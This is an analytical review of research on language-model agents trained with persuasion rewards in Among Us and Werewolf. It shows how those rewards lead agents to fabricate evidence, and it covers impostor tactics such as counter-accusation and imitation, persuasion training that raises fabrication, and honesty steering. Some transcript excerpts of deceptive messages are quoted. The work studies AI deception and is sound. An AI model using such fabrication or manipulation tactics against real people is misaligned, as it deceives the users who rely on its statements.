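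An invented sighting raises a crewmate's expected reward if the accusation has more than a one-third chance of being right. If the chance is lower, the accusation already has a negative expected reward, and the invented sighting makes it more negative. The row for 0.60 is close to these models' accuracy, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the impostor 62 per cent of the time after listening training.

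In a standard first discussion, four players are alive, so a crewmate has three suspects. If it has no evidence, its guess is right one third of the time and earns nothing on average, with or without an invented sighting. If it can rule out one suspect, a guess between the other two is right half the time and earns 0.075 on average, or 0.15 with an invented sighting.

The assumption that an invented sighting doubles the shift may be wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that models were less accurate in the conditions that made them most persuasive. In those conditions, 29.7 per cent of their checkable claims were wrong, compared with an average of 16.0 per cent across the study. But telling one large model to use fabricated information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test of fabrication, because the instruction raised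 the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most persuasive models also made about four times as many checkable claims as average. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, inaccurate claims didn't make the models more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may have been a by-product of making more claims.

Made-up evidence in Among Us could be a similar by-product. A crewmate might learn to add details because they persuade other players, without learning anything about whether the details should be true. The reward would encourage this as long as false details persuade about as well as true ones.

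### How listeners react to accusations in Werewolf

Yang and colleagues' Werewolf benchmark, released in September 2026, tests the premise about listeners on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the 1,224 suspicions and accusations. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of these messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

Direct accusations raised the listener's suspicion of the target by 0.98 when they came from villagers and 0.74 when they came from wolves. Tentative suspicions raised it by only 0.49 and 0.30, respectively. Direct accusations also lowered the listener's suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 if the accuser was a villager and 0.34 if it was a wolf.

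These self-reported shifts don't measure the same thing as the belief survey. The survey's vote probabilities add up to 1, so raising Red's probability lowers another option's. In the benchmark, a model rates each player separately and could become more suspicious of everyone at once. A shift of 0.98 in those ratings is about one step on a seven-step scale, so it can't replace the 0.30 in the worked example.

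Yang and colleagues also compared accusations against real wolves with accusations against villagers. When the listener already trusted an accuser who was a villager, the target's rating rose by 0.94 if the accusation was true and 0.96 if it was false. When the trusted accuser was a wolf, the figures were 0.89 and 0.97. Listeners relied on their trust in the accuser, and whether the accusation was correct made almost no difference. This supports the second premise, although the benchmark separates accusations by whether they were true, not by whether the accuser had invented evidence.

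The strongest models were more careful. In a preliminary test of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a wolf's direct accusation lowered the target's rating by only 0.13 and raised suspicion of the wolf by 0.50. But a wolf that these models already trusted could still mislead them, and its accusations moved them by 0.81 against the target.

### Why truth-trained listeners may still accept lies

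One objection is that the listening loss should stop crewmates from making up evidence. It trains them to identify the real impostor, so they should learn to ignore false evidence, and lying should no longer earn them reward.

However, the listening loss trains listeners to predict who the impostor is, not whether a sighting took place. If players who claim to have seen Red leave are usually right that Red is the impostor, a calibrated listener should believe the accusation, even if half of those players saw nothing. Believing a lie that points to the right player lowers the listener's loss, so training doesn't teach the listener to reject it.

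The objection does limit how much an invented sighting can gain. Suppose that half of all reported sightings are real and point to the impostor 95 per cent of the time. The other half are invented by crewmates whose suspicions are right 60 per cent of the time. Reported sightings are then right 77.5 per cent of the time, so a calibrated listener who hears one raises its belief in the accused to 0.775. A plain accusation that is right 60 per cent of the time raises it only to 0.60. If the listener starts with a belief of one third for each suspect, an inventor earns about 0.18 on average, compared with 0.11 for a plain accusation, because the accuracy of real witnesses makes all reported sightings more credible.

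As more crewmates invent sightings, a reported sighting becomes less reliable, and listeners give it less weight. In the extreme case, they learn no more from it than from "I suspect Red." Inventing a sighting then neither raises nor lowers a crewmate's reward, so training doesn't push crewmates back towards telling the truth. Crewmates who really witnessed something lose the most, because listeners can't tell their reports from invented ones.

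Every training game also included a frozen crewmate, which couldn't learn to discount its teammates' made-up evidence and so kept giving accusations the same weight.

The discussion about Blue's supposed murder suggests that even an obvious falsehood may carry no penalty. Blue was alive, which proved Green's claim wrong, yet Blue accused Red in the next message. Blue may have had other reasons to suspect Red. But if a listener can agree with the conclusion while knowing that the evidence is false, the speaker has no incentive to get the evidence right.

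### Could the models just be misremembering?

A crewmate might also say something false because its model is too small to keep track of the facts. Sarkar and colleagues write that it is unclear whether unsupported statements come from small models' poor recall or would persist in models of any size.

The transcripts somewhat support the memory explanation. A player lying about a murder would do better to name the actual victim, whom the game had just announced. Accusing Red of killing Blue while Blue is present looks more like confusion than deliberate deception. The model also named the wrong room, although the announcement was only a few messages earlier. RWKV's fixed-size memory makes such errors more likely.

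Poor memory and the speaking reward can combine to produce made-up evidence. A model that mixes up names and rooms makes many false statements by accident. When one of them convinces the listeners, the reward makes similar statements more likely, and it has no penalty for false statements. Counting false claims before and after training with the reward would help show how much it contributes. If memory errors were the only cause, false claims shouldn't become more common during training or tend to incriminate the speaker's suspect.

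Larger models without this training provide a partial comparison. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected statements from seven models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, playing another text version of Among Us. Crewmates lied so rarely that, to get enough examples, the researchers had the models replay situations with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that even impostors rarely fabricated facts in the games it studied. However, these results fit both explanations, because the players were larger than the Stanford crewmates and also weren't rewarded for shifting beliefs.

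Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured the change that the Among Us paper didn't. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor received a list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a larger model, which played the judge and stated its probability of convicting after each turn. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest.

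Against a sceptical judge whose belief started at 0.10, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutors had the evidence in front of them and didn't have to recall it from thousands of lines of play. They also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't been trained in.

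In the experiment, a prosecutor earned reward for a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, while a crewmate in Among Us gains only by raising belief in the real impostor. The prosecutors therefore had more reason to mislead than crewmates do. The same model also played the judge and counted the fabrications, so any blind spots it had would affect both the verdicts and the count.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own fabrications. They took false claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. Models from later in training classified more of the same false claims as true, and they made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor than outside it. Some fabrications were therefore errors that the model couldn't detect, and rewarding persuasion made it worse at detecting them.

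Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they used misaligned tactics, such as fabricating evidence or pressuring the judge, about as often per game as before. If the same holds in Among Us, a crewmate played by a larger model with a perfect memory could still invent sightings.

### Adding truth to the reward

Sarkar and colleagues say the false statements could be dangerous outside the game and call truthfulness an important direction for future work. The obvious change is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each false report, which is possible because the game records what every player saw. In the worked example, an invented sighting adds at most 0.30 to the reward per listener, so with two other crewmates listening, a penalty of 0.60 would cancel the gain.

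Wei and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic a prosecutor used. After 200 training steps, these tactics had fallen by more than half in both models, mostly because the prosecutors tried to pressure the judge less often. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. The penalty also made training less effective at improving persuasion, and the shift in the judge's belief grew by only about a quarter. The models did better when they first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor then cut its misaligned tactics by 60 per cent and still increased the shift by nearly half.

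A crewmate could easily avoid a penalty on false reports by accusing someone without citing evidence. The message "The Imposter is Player Green" reports no sighting, so it would not be penalised even if the speaker had seen nothing. Training might therefore replace invented evidence with unsupported accusations, unless the reward also favoured true sightings that other players could use.

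## Training impostors against the crewmates

The crewmates had been compared against an impostor that was easy to beat, so Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors too. They reversed the sign of the speaking reward for the impostors and trained the two sides in turn against each other. After a few rounds, the crewmates won between 51 and 56 per cent of their games, depending on the random seed.

### The speaking reward with its sign reversed

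The impostor minimises this loss, in the same notation as the crewmates' loss:

L = −Σₜ [ γᵗ(*R*ₜ − λ_S *r*ₜ) − λ_NL log(π / π₀) ]

*R*ₜ is now the impostor's reward from the game, which is +1 when the crew loses and −1 when the crew wins. *r*ₜ is still the change in B, the crewmates' summed belief in the true impostor. Because of the minus sign, the impostor earns reward when its message lowers B. Like all the trained models, the impostor also learns to predict its next observation.

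In the invented discussion used earlier, B fell from 1.50 to 1.20 when Red, the impostor, accused Green, so Red earns 0.30. Blue's accusation of Green then lowered B by another 0.40, but Red earns nothing for that, even if Red's message persuaded Blue to make it.

The impostor's loss has no listening term. That term rewards a high probability of voting for the true impostor, so it would teach the impostor to vote for itself. B also leaves out the impostor's own beliefs, so an impostor can't gain reward by persuading itself, whereas a crewmate can under the printed formula.

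The inverted reward covers only what the impostor says, so the impostor can earn more by talking when it is already under suspicion. If nobody suspects it, B is close to 0 and talking can earn it almost nothing. If all three crewmates saw it near the body, B might start at 2.4, and the impostor could earn up to 2.4 by convincing them it is innocent. Only the reward for winning discourages it from being careless.

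### What the impostor gains from knowing the answer

A crewmate earns a reward for persuading others only if it has guessed the impostor correctly. In the earlier worked example, a crewmate earned 0.30 from each listener for a correct accusation and lost 0.15 for a wrong one, because the listener's belief that the real impostor was guilty fell by that amount.

An impostor that accuses an innocent player causes the same fall on purpose, so it earns 0.15 from each listener every time. A crewmate would have to be right two-thirds of the time to earn as much on average, slightly more often than the 62 per cent the model reached after listening training. A crewmate that saw the murder earns 0.30 from each listener, more than the impostor, because it knows its accusation is right.

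Because the impostor already knows who the impostor is, it can also invent evidence without risking its reward. A crewmate who invents evidence loses reward when it points to the wrong player, whereas the impostor's reward doubles if a false claim about someone else shifts beliefs twice as much. The impostor doesn't need its own theory either, because suspicion of any other player benefits it, so it can add to whatever suspicion the crewmates already have of each other.

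These figures assume that listeners react to every speaker in the same way. But the listening loss gives crewmates a reason to learn which messages come from impostors. Crewmates also send six of the eight messages in the first discussion of a standard game.

### An earlier reward for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) had already tried a reward of this kind in a game without language. They called their method Bayesian belief manipulation. The main version of their game, Rescue the General, has four blue players, one red and one green, who move around a map. The blue players know the direction of a general, and two of them must drag him to the map's edge. The red player must find him and shoot him, and the green player harvests trees. Only red can see the others' roles. Since nobody can talk, the others have to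 infer a player's role from where it walks and when it shoots.

Red's bonus depends on how each action would look to another player:

ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ_z P(*z*) π_z(*a*)

The numerator is the probability that a red player would take action *a* in this situation. The denominator is the probability that a player of unknown role would take it, averaged over the three roles and weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply its belief that the player is red by ρ. Red's bonus is −log ρ. If a red player would take an action 40 per cent of the time and a player of unknown role 20 per cent, ρ is 2 and red loses 0.69. If the figures are 10 and 20 per cent, ρ is 0.5 and red gains 0.69.

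Red has to estimate these quantities, including the observer's beliefs, with a network that learns during training. The Among Us software reads the listeners' probabilities directly, so its reward is more accurate. The two rewards also treat small suspicions differently. Bayesian belief manipulation gives the same reward for halving a belief from 0.02 to 0.01 as from 0.50 to 0.25, whereas the inverted speaking reward gives 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Plain probabilities suit a vote better, because a suspicion of 2 per cent rarely gets anyone ejected. But the Bayesian bonus applies to every action, so red is penalized for a revealing move immediately, while an Among Us impostor is penalized only if the move later leads to a loss.

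Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus for red, scaled to about a quarter of its reward, and four without it. By the end, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they faced a red player trained to deceive and 0.707 otherwise. A blue player who knew only how many players had each role would score 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left blue players worse informed than if they had seen nothing. The data are too noisy to support that conclusion, because the 95 per cent margins are 0.08 and 0.07, so the two intervals overlap and both contain 0.659.

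The impostors' average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss counts −10 and a win +10, so they still lost most of their games. The crewmates took longer to learn to win but ended up doing about as well. Misleading the other players therefore won the impostors few additional games.

Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, but green became increasingly deceptive even though it never received one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect this was because red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to survive blue's hostility. The game's own reward was also enough for the werewolves in *One Model, All Roles* to learn to hide their identities and raise their win rate from about 55 to 72 per cent, though their model had first trained on games played by human experts. Sarkar and colleagues report no impostor trained on the game reward alone, so it is unknown how much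 the inverted reward added in Among Us.

### Taking turns to train

Self-play starts from "base models", a term the paper uses for both the original RWKV and the version with listening training. The crewmates train first, against an impostor that doesn't learn, which produces the full policy from the first-iteration comparison. An impostor then trains against those crewmates, whose parameters stay fixed. New crewmates train against that impostor, and so on. One crewmate always uses the frozen listening-only policy.

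Holding one side fixed makes the problem much easier, because the opponent becomes a stable part of the environment and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. But training can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player trained to beat rock will play paper, the next opponent will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each player beats the previous one without being any better overall. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria in games, notes that earlier methods usually cycled like this or diverged.

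The frozen crewmate may give the impostor a lasting advantage. This crewmate's beliefs count towards B like anyone else's, and it reacts to accusations in the same way in every round, so an impostor may partly learn to mislead this one player. If so, a crew whose four members all kept learning might do better than these results suggest.

### How to read the exploitability curves

Beating the previous opponent proves little, so Sarkar and colleagues also asked how badly each policy does against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call a policy's most damaging opponent its best response. A policy's exploitability is how far its result against that opponent falls below the result when both sides play perfectly.

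The published chart has two lines, both showing the crewmates' win rate:

- The lower line takes the crewmates from each round and pits them against an impostor trained to beat them.
- The upper line takes the impostor from each round and pits it against crewmates trained to beat it.

If the lines are at 0.30 and 0.80, a suitable impostor can limit the current crewmates to winning 30 per cent of games, while better crewmates could win 80 per cent against the current impostor, so both sides can still improve a lot. If the lines are at 0.52 and 0.55, neither trained opponent has found much to exploit.

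The chart can show tricks that an ordinary win rate doesn't. The silent crewmates from early training won almost every game. But an impostor trained against them would learn to stay silent too, and the lower line would drop far below their original win rate.

The final crewmates don't show this pattern. The lower line rises sharply between the base models and the first trained crewmates, which had only faced an impostor that didn't learn. These crewmates did fairly well even against an impostor trained to beat them, which is the experiment's best evidence that their success didn't depend on a trick. The curves then converge within a few rounds to a win rate between 0.51 and 0.56 in the three runs.

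The crew's win rate changes with the number of tasks and players, and nothing in the rules makes the sides equal, so a rate just above one half doesn't mean that the crew barely beats chance. It's also hard to say whether 0.51 to 0.56 is good play, because Sarkar and colleagues report no human games with these rules.

### What a trained opponent can miss

The paper calls the crewmates' policies "very robust", and Sarkar and colleagues say on their poster that the learned conventions are "hard to exploit". Both claims depend on training having found an impostor close to the best response. A trained impostor can't do more damage than the best response, but it may do much less, in which case the true lower curve lies below the published one. By the same reasoning, the true upper curve may lie above the published one. Both errors bring the published curves closer together, so the curves could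 also converge because training had stalled on both sides.

Timbers and colleagues measured the size of such errors in games where they knew the exact answer. In Leduc, a very small form of poker, their trained opponent found 86 per cent of the possible gain against a player who acted at random. In a much larger poker game, it found only 69 per cent against a player who always called, while a simple hand-designed method found 99 per cent. Always calling is an obvious weakness, and the trained opponent could search ahead and consult the other player's policy, whereas the Among Us impostor had no search and had to learn from playing.

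Their paper also gives a reason to value an imperfect test. A strong chess player with one hidden weakness and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, because a perfect opponent beats both every time, but they differ in how much training an opponent needs to beat them. By that standard, the failure of several rounds of training to produce an impostor that beat the crewmates easily counts in their favour. This result supports calling the crewmates "hard to exploit", at least for an impostor like this one, more than it supports calling them "very robust".

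The impostor's aim also differed from what the curves measure. A true best response would try only to make the crew lose, but this impostor also earned reward for lowering B, with a fall of 1.0 counting half as much as the difference between losing and winning. It may therefore have learned to reduce suspicion in ways that seldom changed the result, as red apparently did in Rescue the General. Training several impostors with different weights on this reward, and reporting the crew's lowest win rate, would be a harder test.

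Sarkar and colleagues conclude that impostors were "unable to break the crewmates' coordination during discussions", but the curves don't show this. The impostor might have become better at misleading the crew while the crew became faster at its tasks.

### Stronger and less familiar impostors

Sarkar and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 billion parameters as impostors, and these could write at most 20 tokens at a time. The length limit may matter, because when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to steer votes away from the Werewolf, its messages grew longer in all four runs, though some other models improved without writing much more.

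In the same experiment, the effect of training the Minion depended heavily on the model. Training raised the werewolf side's win rate by 48.0 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B and 16.5 with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4.1 to 6.1 with the other three. The other players weren't learning, so they couldn't adapt as the Among Us crewmates did. Still, with differences this large, results from one small impostor model are weak evidence of what others could do.

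Larger models might also help the impostor more than the crew. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us* (2025) tested 18 language models in its own version of the game and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If that holds here, using a larger model for every player could lower the crewmates' win rate, even though each crewmate would be more capable.

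An unfamiliar impostor may cause trouble even if it is no stronger. In Mirakhor's tests of two-player Hanabi, agents trained with MAPPO scored 23.89 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 1.86 with agents from other runs of the same method. Hanabi is cooperative, but a crewmate's judgement of an impostor may also depend on how the impostor usually talks. Swapping impostors among the three Among Us runs would test this without new training. Aitchison and colleagues similarly tested each of their eight runs against opponents from all eight.

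Zhang and colleagues tested their trained villagers against unfamiliar wolves, some of them much larger models, but none of those wolves had trained against the villagers. The Among Us impostors had trained against their opponents but were small. Other researchers could run a harder test by training a larger impostor against the released crewmates.

Even that would measure how often the impostor wins rather than how well it deceives. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor's thesis on AmongUs-X, reports that ratings based on win rates reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but did not capture the impostors' deception at all.

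## Which deceptive tactics the impostors showed

Sarkar and colleagues describe two tactics that impostors used in their messages to deceive the crew. Impostors tried to shift blame by counter-accusing a crewmate, and they imitated the way crewmates talk, which sometimes fooled the crew. The researchers noticed these tactics by reading discussions and give no counts. The paper and the project page together print nine discussions containing 18 impostor messages, which are enough to show what the tactics looked like but too few to show how common they were.

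### Six tactics and what they earn

The inverted speaking reward is positive for any message that makes crewmates suspect the impostor less, whatever method it uses. The table lists six methods. Reward amounts are per listener and come from the earlier example, in which a listener initially gives each of three suspects a one-third chance of being the impostor.

| Tactic | What the speaker does | What the inverted reward pays | Evidence from the Among Us impostors |
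|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Blames another player without having been accused | 0.15 | Several examples in the transcripts |
| Counter-accusation | Answers an accusation by blaming someone else | Often more, because there is more suspicion to remove | Reported |
| Denial | Rejects an accusation | Little, if innocent players deny guilt as often | One evasive example |
| Alibi | Gives a false account of its own whereabouts | A gain from listeners who believe it, a loss from those who can refute it | None reported |
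| Fabricated evidence against another | Claims a sighting it didn't make | 0.30, if the sighting doubles the shift | No clear example |
| Imitation of crewmates' speech | Borrows crewmates' phrases or style | Nothing directly, but it avoids the loss from sounding like an impostor | Reported, and sometimes successful |

An accusation works less well on the crewmate it names, who knows it is innocent and may become more suspicious of the accuser. If three crewmates are alive, the impostor can still win over the other two. If only two are alive, the impostor has just one other crewmate to persuade, but that is enough to win, because two votes out of three eject a player and the impostor wins when a single crewmate is left.

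An impostor has more to gain from a counter-accusation because the accusation against it has just made listeners more suspicious. A denial is also meant to reduce that suspicion, but innocent players deny guilt too, so a calibrated listener learns little from it. A denial could even backfire if the speaker names itself, since naming a player tends to draw votes against that player.

An alibi is riskier than a bare accusation such as "Green is the impostor" because it gives listeners a specific claim to check. Suppose Red claims to have been in room (0,1) during the murder. A listener that believes this lowers its belief in Red's guilt from 0.33 to 0.20, which gives Red a reward of 0.13. A listener that was in room (0,1) and didn't see Red raises its belief to 0.90, and Red loses 0.57. With these numbers, the alibi increases Red's expected reward only if each listener has less than a 19 per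 cent chance of being able to refute it. On a 2 by 2 grid, a crewmate in a random room has a 25 per cent chance of having been in the one Red names, although it may have been busy with a task and seen nothing.

### What the transcripts contain

Sarkar and colleagues don't say which version of the impostor produced the transcripts. When they compared crewmate versions, the impostor used the listening-only policy, which wasn't trained to mislead anyone. Some or all of these impostors may never have received the inverted reward. The group ejected the impostor in six discussions, an innocent player in two and nobody in one. These are selected examples, so the totals aren't a success rate.

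Player Pink, the impostor in a discussion with two crewmates, Orange and Purple, had the clearest success. Orange spoke first and mentioned Pink, but its message broke off before it accused anyone. Pink then called Orange "the likely imposter". Purple accused Pink, Orange accused Purple, and Pink used its second turn to blame "Player Cubie", who doesn't exist. Purple accused Pink again but voted with Pink against Orange, and Pink won.

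Sarkar and colleagues credit Pink with convincing Purple, but Purple first responded to Pink's accusation by accusing Pink. Orange then accused Purple, which gave Purple its own reason to turn against Orange, since Purple knew it was innocent. Pink made its accusation before anyone had accused it, so the clearest success in the samples is a plain accusation rather than a counter-accusation.

Player Orange, the impostor in another game, did make a counter-accusation, but it failed. Red first called Orange the impostor, and Yellow joined in. Orange replied that Red was "the most suspicious Player". When Yellow announced a vote for Orange, Orange answered, "I vote Player Yellow". With only two crewmates left, Orange needed to turn one against the other. Instead it accused both, which gave each a reason to distrust it, and they voted it out.

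Player Blue revealed that it was the impostor while imitating two crewmates. Green had said that the other crewmates were suspicious of Blue, and Pink had said that it hoped to "remain a trusted" before its message cut off. On its next turn, Blue repeated Green's sentence but replaced its own name with Pink's. This was a competent counter-accusation because it redirected the suspicion in words a crewmate had just used. But Blue then added, "It's my hope to remain the Imposter". Blue probably copied the form of Pink's sentence and filled in its own role, which the game had stated in Blue's history. Green and Pink both said they had noticed suspicious activities by Blue, and the group ejected it.

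Player Red's imitation was also careless. In the discussion where Green named the wrong room for the body, Red's last message repeated the mistake by opening with Green's words, "The dead body in room (1,0)". Red was the killer, and the game had announced that the body was in room (2,0). Blue also copied Red. Red had earlier said, "I believe Player Green is the Imposter", and Blue later used the same sentence to accuse Red, changing only the name.

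Player Purple came close to winning by agreeing with a crewmate. Pink suspected Red, who was innocent, and Purple supported this twice. Each of the three then received one vote, so nobody left the game. If no player voted for itself, there are only two ways this could have happened:

- Pink voted for Red, Red for Purple, and Purple for Pink. Both crewmates voted as they had spoken, and Purple threw away a win by not voting for Red.
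- Pink voted for Purple, Red for Pink, and Purple for Red. Purple voted as it had spoken, but Pink didn't follow its own accusation.

Either way, the vote went badly for the impostor after a discussion that had gone well. The inverted reward would have credited Purple for any suspicion it removed during the discussion, even if its own vote then wasted the advantage.

The closest thing to an alibi is in a sample on Sarkar and colleagues' project page. After an accusation, Player 4 says, "I see no other Crewmates in this room", and adds that it has noticed nothing suspicious. The quoted sentence resembles one of the game's descriptions. It names no room or time, so nobody can check it, and a player who claims to have been alone has no witness. In another sample, Player 3 responds to an accusation by saying that it sees nothing suspicious and that its accuser is "probably not telling the truth",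 which is partly an evasive denial and partly a counter-accusation. On its next turn, Player 3 says it doesn't have to contribute. The group ejected the impostor in both games.

In the third sample on the page, the impostor produced only menu options and a line about its kill cooldown. It used no recognisable tactic and escaped the vote because the crewmates were confused.

No impostor plainly denies being the impostor in the 18 messages, though an innocent player does in one discussion. No impostor clearly claims a false sighting of another player either. This is surprising, because crewmates invented murders in four of the six discussions in the paper, and an impostor can invent evidence with less risk to its reward. Bare accusations may already have worked well enough, or the reason may be that these impostors had no training in deception. Sarkar and colleagues write that both sides made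 statements without evidence, so impostors may have fabricated sightings in discussions the paper doesn't include.

### Copied or learned

Impostors that used a base model showed similar behaviour, to a lesser degree, against strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given without changing its parameters. An impostor that has just read two messages of the form "Player X is the Imposter" is likely to write a third, which helps it if it names anyone but itself.

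On this explanation, some of the impostors' deception came from the crewmates' training. When crewmates make clear accusations against each other, an impostor has better sentences to copy, which would explain why even a base model could shift blame when it played against strong crewmates.

Blue's slip and Red's wrong room fit this account well, but Red's accusation of Green doesn't. Only two players had spoken before it, and both had said they didn't know. Only one player was dead, so this was the first discussion of the game and Red had no earlier accusation to copy. Red must have drawn on its training or on the original model's general knowledge of such games.

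It is even harder to show that training taught impostors to sound like crewmates. Both sides start from the same language model, and training teaches both to predict the game's descriptions, so they would talk alike even if neither imitated the other. Blue copied a particular sentence, which is stronger evidence of imitation than a shared style.

Sarkar and colleagues didn't count the tactics before and after training, but other researchers could do so with the released models. They could have untrained, listening-only and trained impostors play against the same crewmates, then label each message by tactic. Because the speaking order is random, the impostor speaks first in a quarter of four-player discussions. When it speaks first in a game's first discussion, it has no earlier messages to copy, so if trained impostors accused others more often in that position, copying couldn't explain the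 increase. To separate the effect of the inverted reward from that of the game reward, researchers would still need to train a new impostor on the game reward alone.

*Telling FIBS* offers a method for part of the labelling. In its Among Us data, a language model twice judged each public statement against what the speaker knew, and the researchers kept a statement only if both judgments agreed. They also excluded statements that misled without asserting anything false. A study of tactics would need to keep those, because an impostor can mislead a crew by agreeing with an honest mistake, as Purple did.

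### What larger models do without this training

Larger models can deceive in Among Us without any training on the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each player the rules and its objective in a prompt, but didn't tell any of them to lie. Impostors still deceived the crew because their objective required it. So deception by an impostor with the inverted reward isn't enough to show that it learned to deceive from that reward.

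In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted individual tactics in a three-dimensional version of the game that they built in Minecraft. Models that process images as well as text play as two impostors and six crewmates. Two researchers identified 23 deceptive tactics in 48 game logs, and a language model then labelled the tactics in 192 games. The table lists five of the tactics, with the correlation (from −1 to +1) between how often each occurred in a game and whether the impostors won.

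| Tactic | Total | Average per game | Correlation with an impostor win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-accusation | 1,610 | 8.4 | +0.16 |
| Alibi | 692 | 3.6 | −0.02 |
| False eyewitness testimony | 369 | 1.9 | +0.06 |
| Turning a target's own words to use | 286 | 1.5 | +0.21 |
| Killing with attention to witnesses | 618 | 3.2 | +0.43 |

Counter-accusation was the most common spoken tactic, which matches what Sarkar and colleagues noticed. Alibis were also frequent here, though they were absent from Sarkar and colleagues' transcripts. In half of the impostor set-ups, the prompt described deception tactics and gave worked examples, so some of these alibis may have come from the instructions.

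The correlations are weak evidence of which tactics help, because an impostor that survives longer attends more meetings and so has more chances to use every spoken tactic. Killing while watching for witnesses is also a direct way to win, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour they label deceptive may just be good play.

A larger study found a very different mix of tactics. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, prompted copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games in groups of four to eight. The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort utterances into three forms of deception:

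- Falsification is stating something the speaker knows to be false.
- Concealment is leaving out relevant facts.
- Equivocation is using vague language that misleads while remaining technically true.

Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the utterances that Gemini coded as deceptive, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. Ahn and colleagues group their spoken tactics under the same three headings, but their totals are about 92 per cent falsification and 1 per cent equivocation.

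Differences in labelling probably explain much of the gap, though the models and prompts also differed. Ahn and colleagues class every counter-accusation as falsification. The Llama study's published list of categories has none for an honest statement. If Gemini worked from that list, it had to label ordinary proposals as some form of deception, and equivocation was the easiest fit. A separate analysis in the same study classified 98 per cent of all utterances as attempts to get others to do something, such as proposals and requests. The 91.2 per cent may therefore include many harmless remarks.

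The same problem would arise with the Stanford transcripts. Purple's "I think it is Player Red" is a false accusation under one scheme and could be classed as a hedged opinion under the other. A count of the impostors' tactics would mean little without clear rules for such cases.

### Whether deception wins games

In the Llama study, the amount of each kind of deception didn't predict who won. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections usually also have more meetings, which produce more utterances of every kind.

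Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested the value of deception by trying to remove it. They found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, using 50 scenarios in which the model either admits or hides a mistake. The model then played in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of Among Us. Whenever an impostor's activation fell on the dishonest side of a threshold, the software pushed it towards the honest side. The crewmates played without this intervention.

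Moving every dishonest activation to a fixed target cut the impostors' win rate from 51 per cent to 5 per cent. Mirroring each dishonest activation across the threshold instead cut it to 20 per cent. Mirroring barely changes an activation that is only slightly dishonest.

The figure of 20 per cent is easier to interpret. The fixed-target method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 16 points, so some of the drop to 5 per cent may come from worse play. The mirroring method lowered the score by about 3 points. These results contradict Herbster and colleagues' claim that neither method measurably reduced capability. Their test on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, supports the main result. The fixed-target method lowered that model's MMLU score by less than one point, and steering impostors towards honesty still raised the crew's win rate well above its starting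 level.

Deception therefore seemed not to affect winning in the Llama 3.2 games, but removing it eliminated most of the Llama-3.3-70B impostors' wins. The results may differ mainly because the two experiments made different comparisons. In the 1,100 Llama 3.2 games, presumably nearly all the impostors were hiding their role, and they differed only in how they did it. Steering may have stopped the Llama-3.3-70B impostors from hiding it at all. Suppose an impostor wins half its games if it conceals its role, whether it hedges or lies, but only one in ten if it admits the role. Comparing hedgers with liars would then show no difference, but forcing impostors to be honest would greatly reduce their wins.

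Suspicion could also hide a benefit of deception in the 1,100 games. A suspected impostor has more reason to deceive and is already more likely to lose, so frequent deception will tend to appear in games that are going badly, even if it helps. An experimenter can avoid this problem by directly changing how honest the impostor is.

However, steering can change more than what an impostor says in meetings, because the same model also chooses whom to follow and when to kill. A steered impostor might confess, hesitate to kill or plan badly. Herbster and colleagues report who won but not how often the steered impostors did any of these things. The result is good evidence that something along this honesty direction matters for winning, but it doesn't show whether the impostors stopped giving alibis, stopped accusing others or became less willing to kill.

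A simpler test with the Stanford models could isolate the effect of speech. The software could let a trained impostor move, kill and vote as usual but replace each of its messages with "I don't know", which crewmates also say. If the crew won about as often as before, the impostor's spoken tactics contributed little to its wins. If the crew won much more often, a second run could restore only the impostor's accusations to measure how much of its advantage returned.
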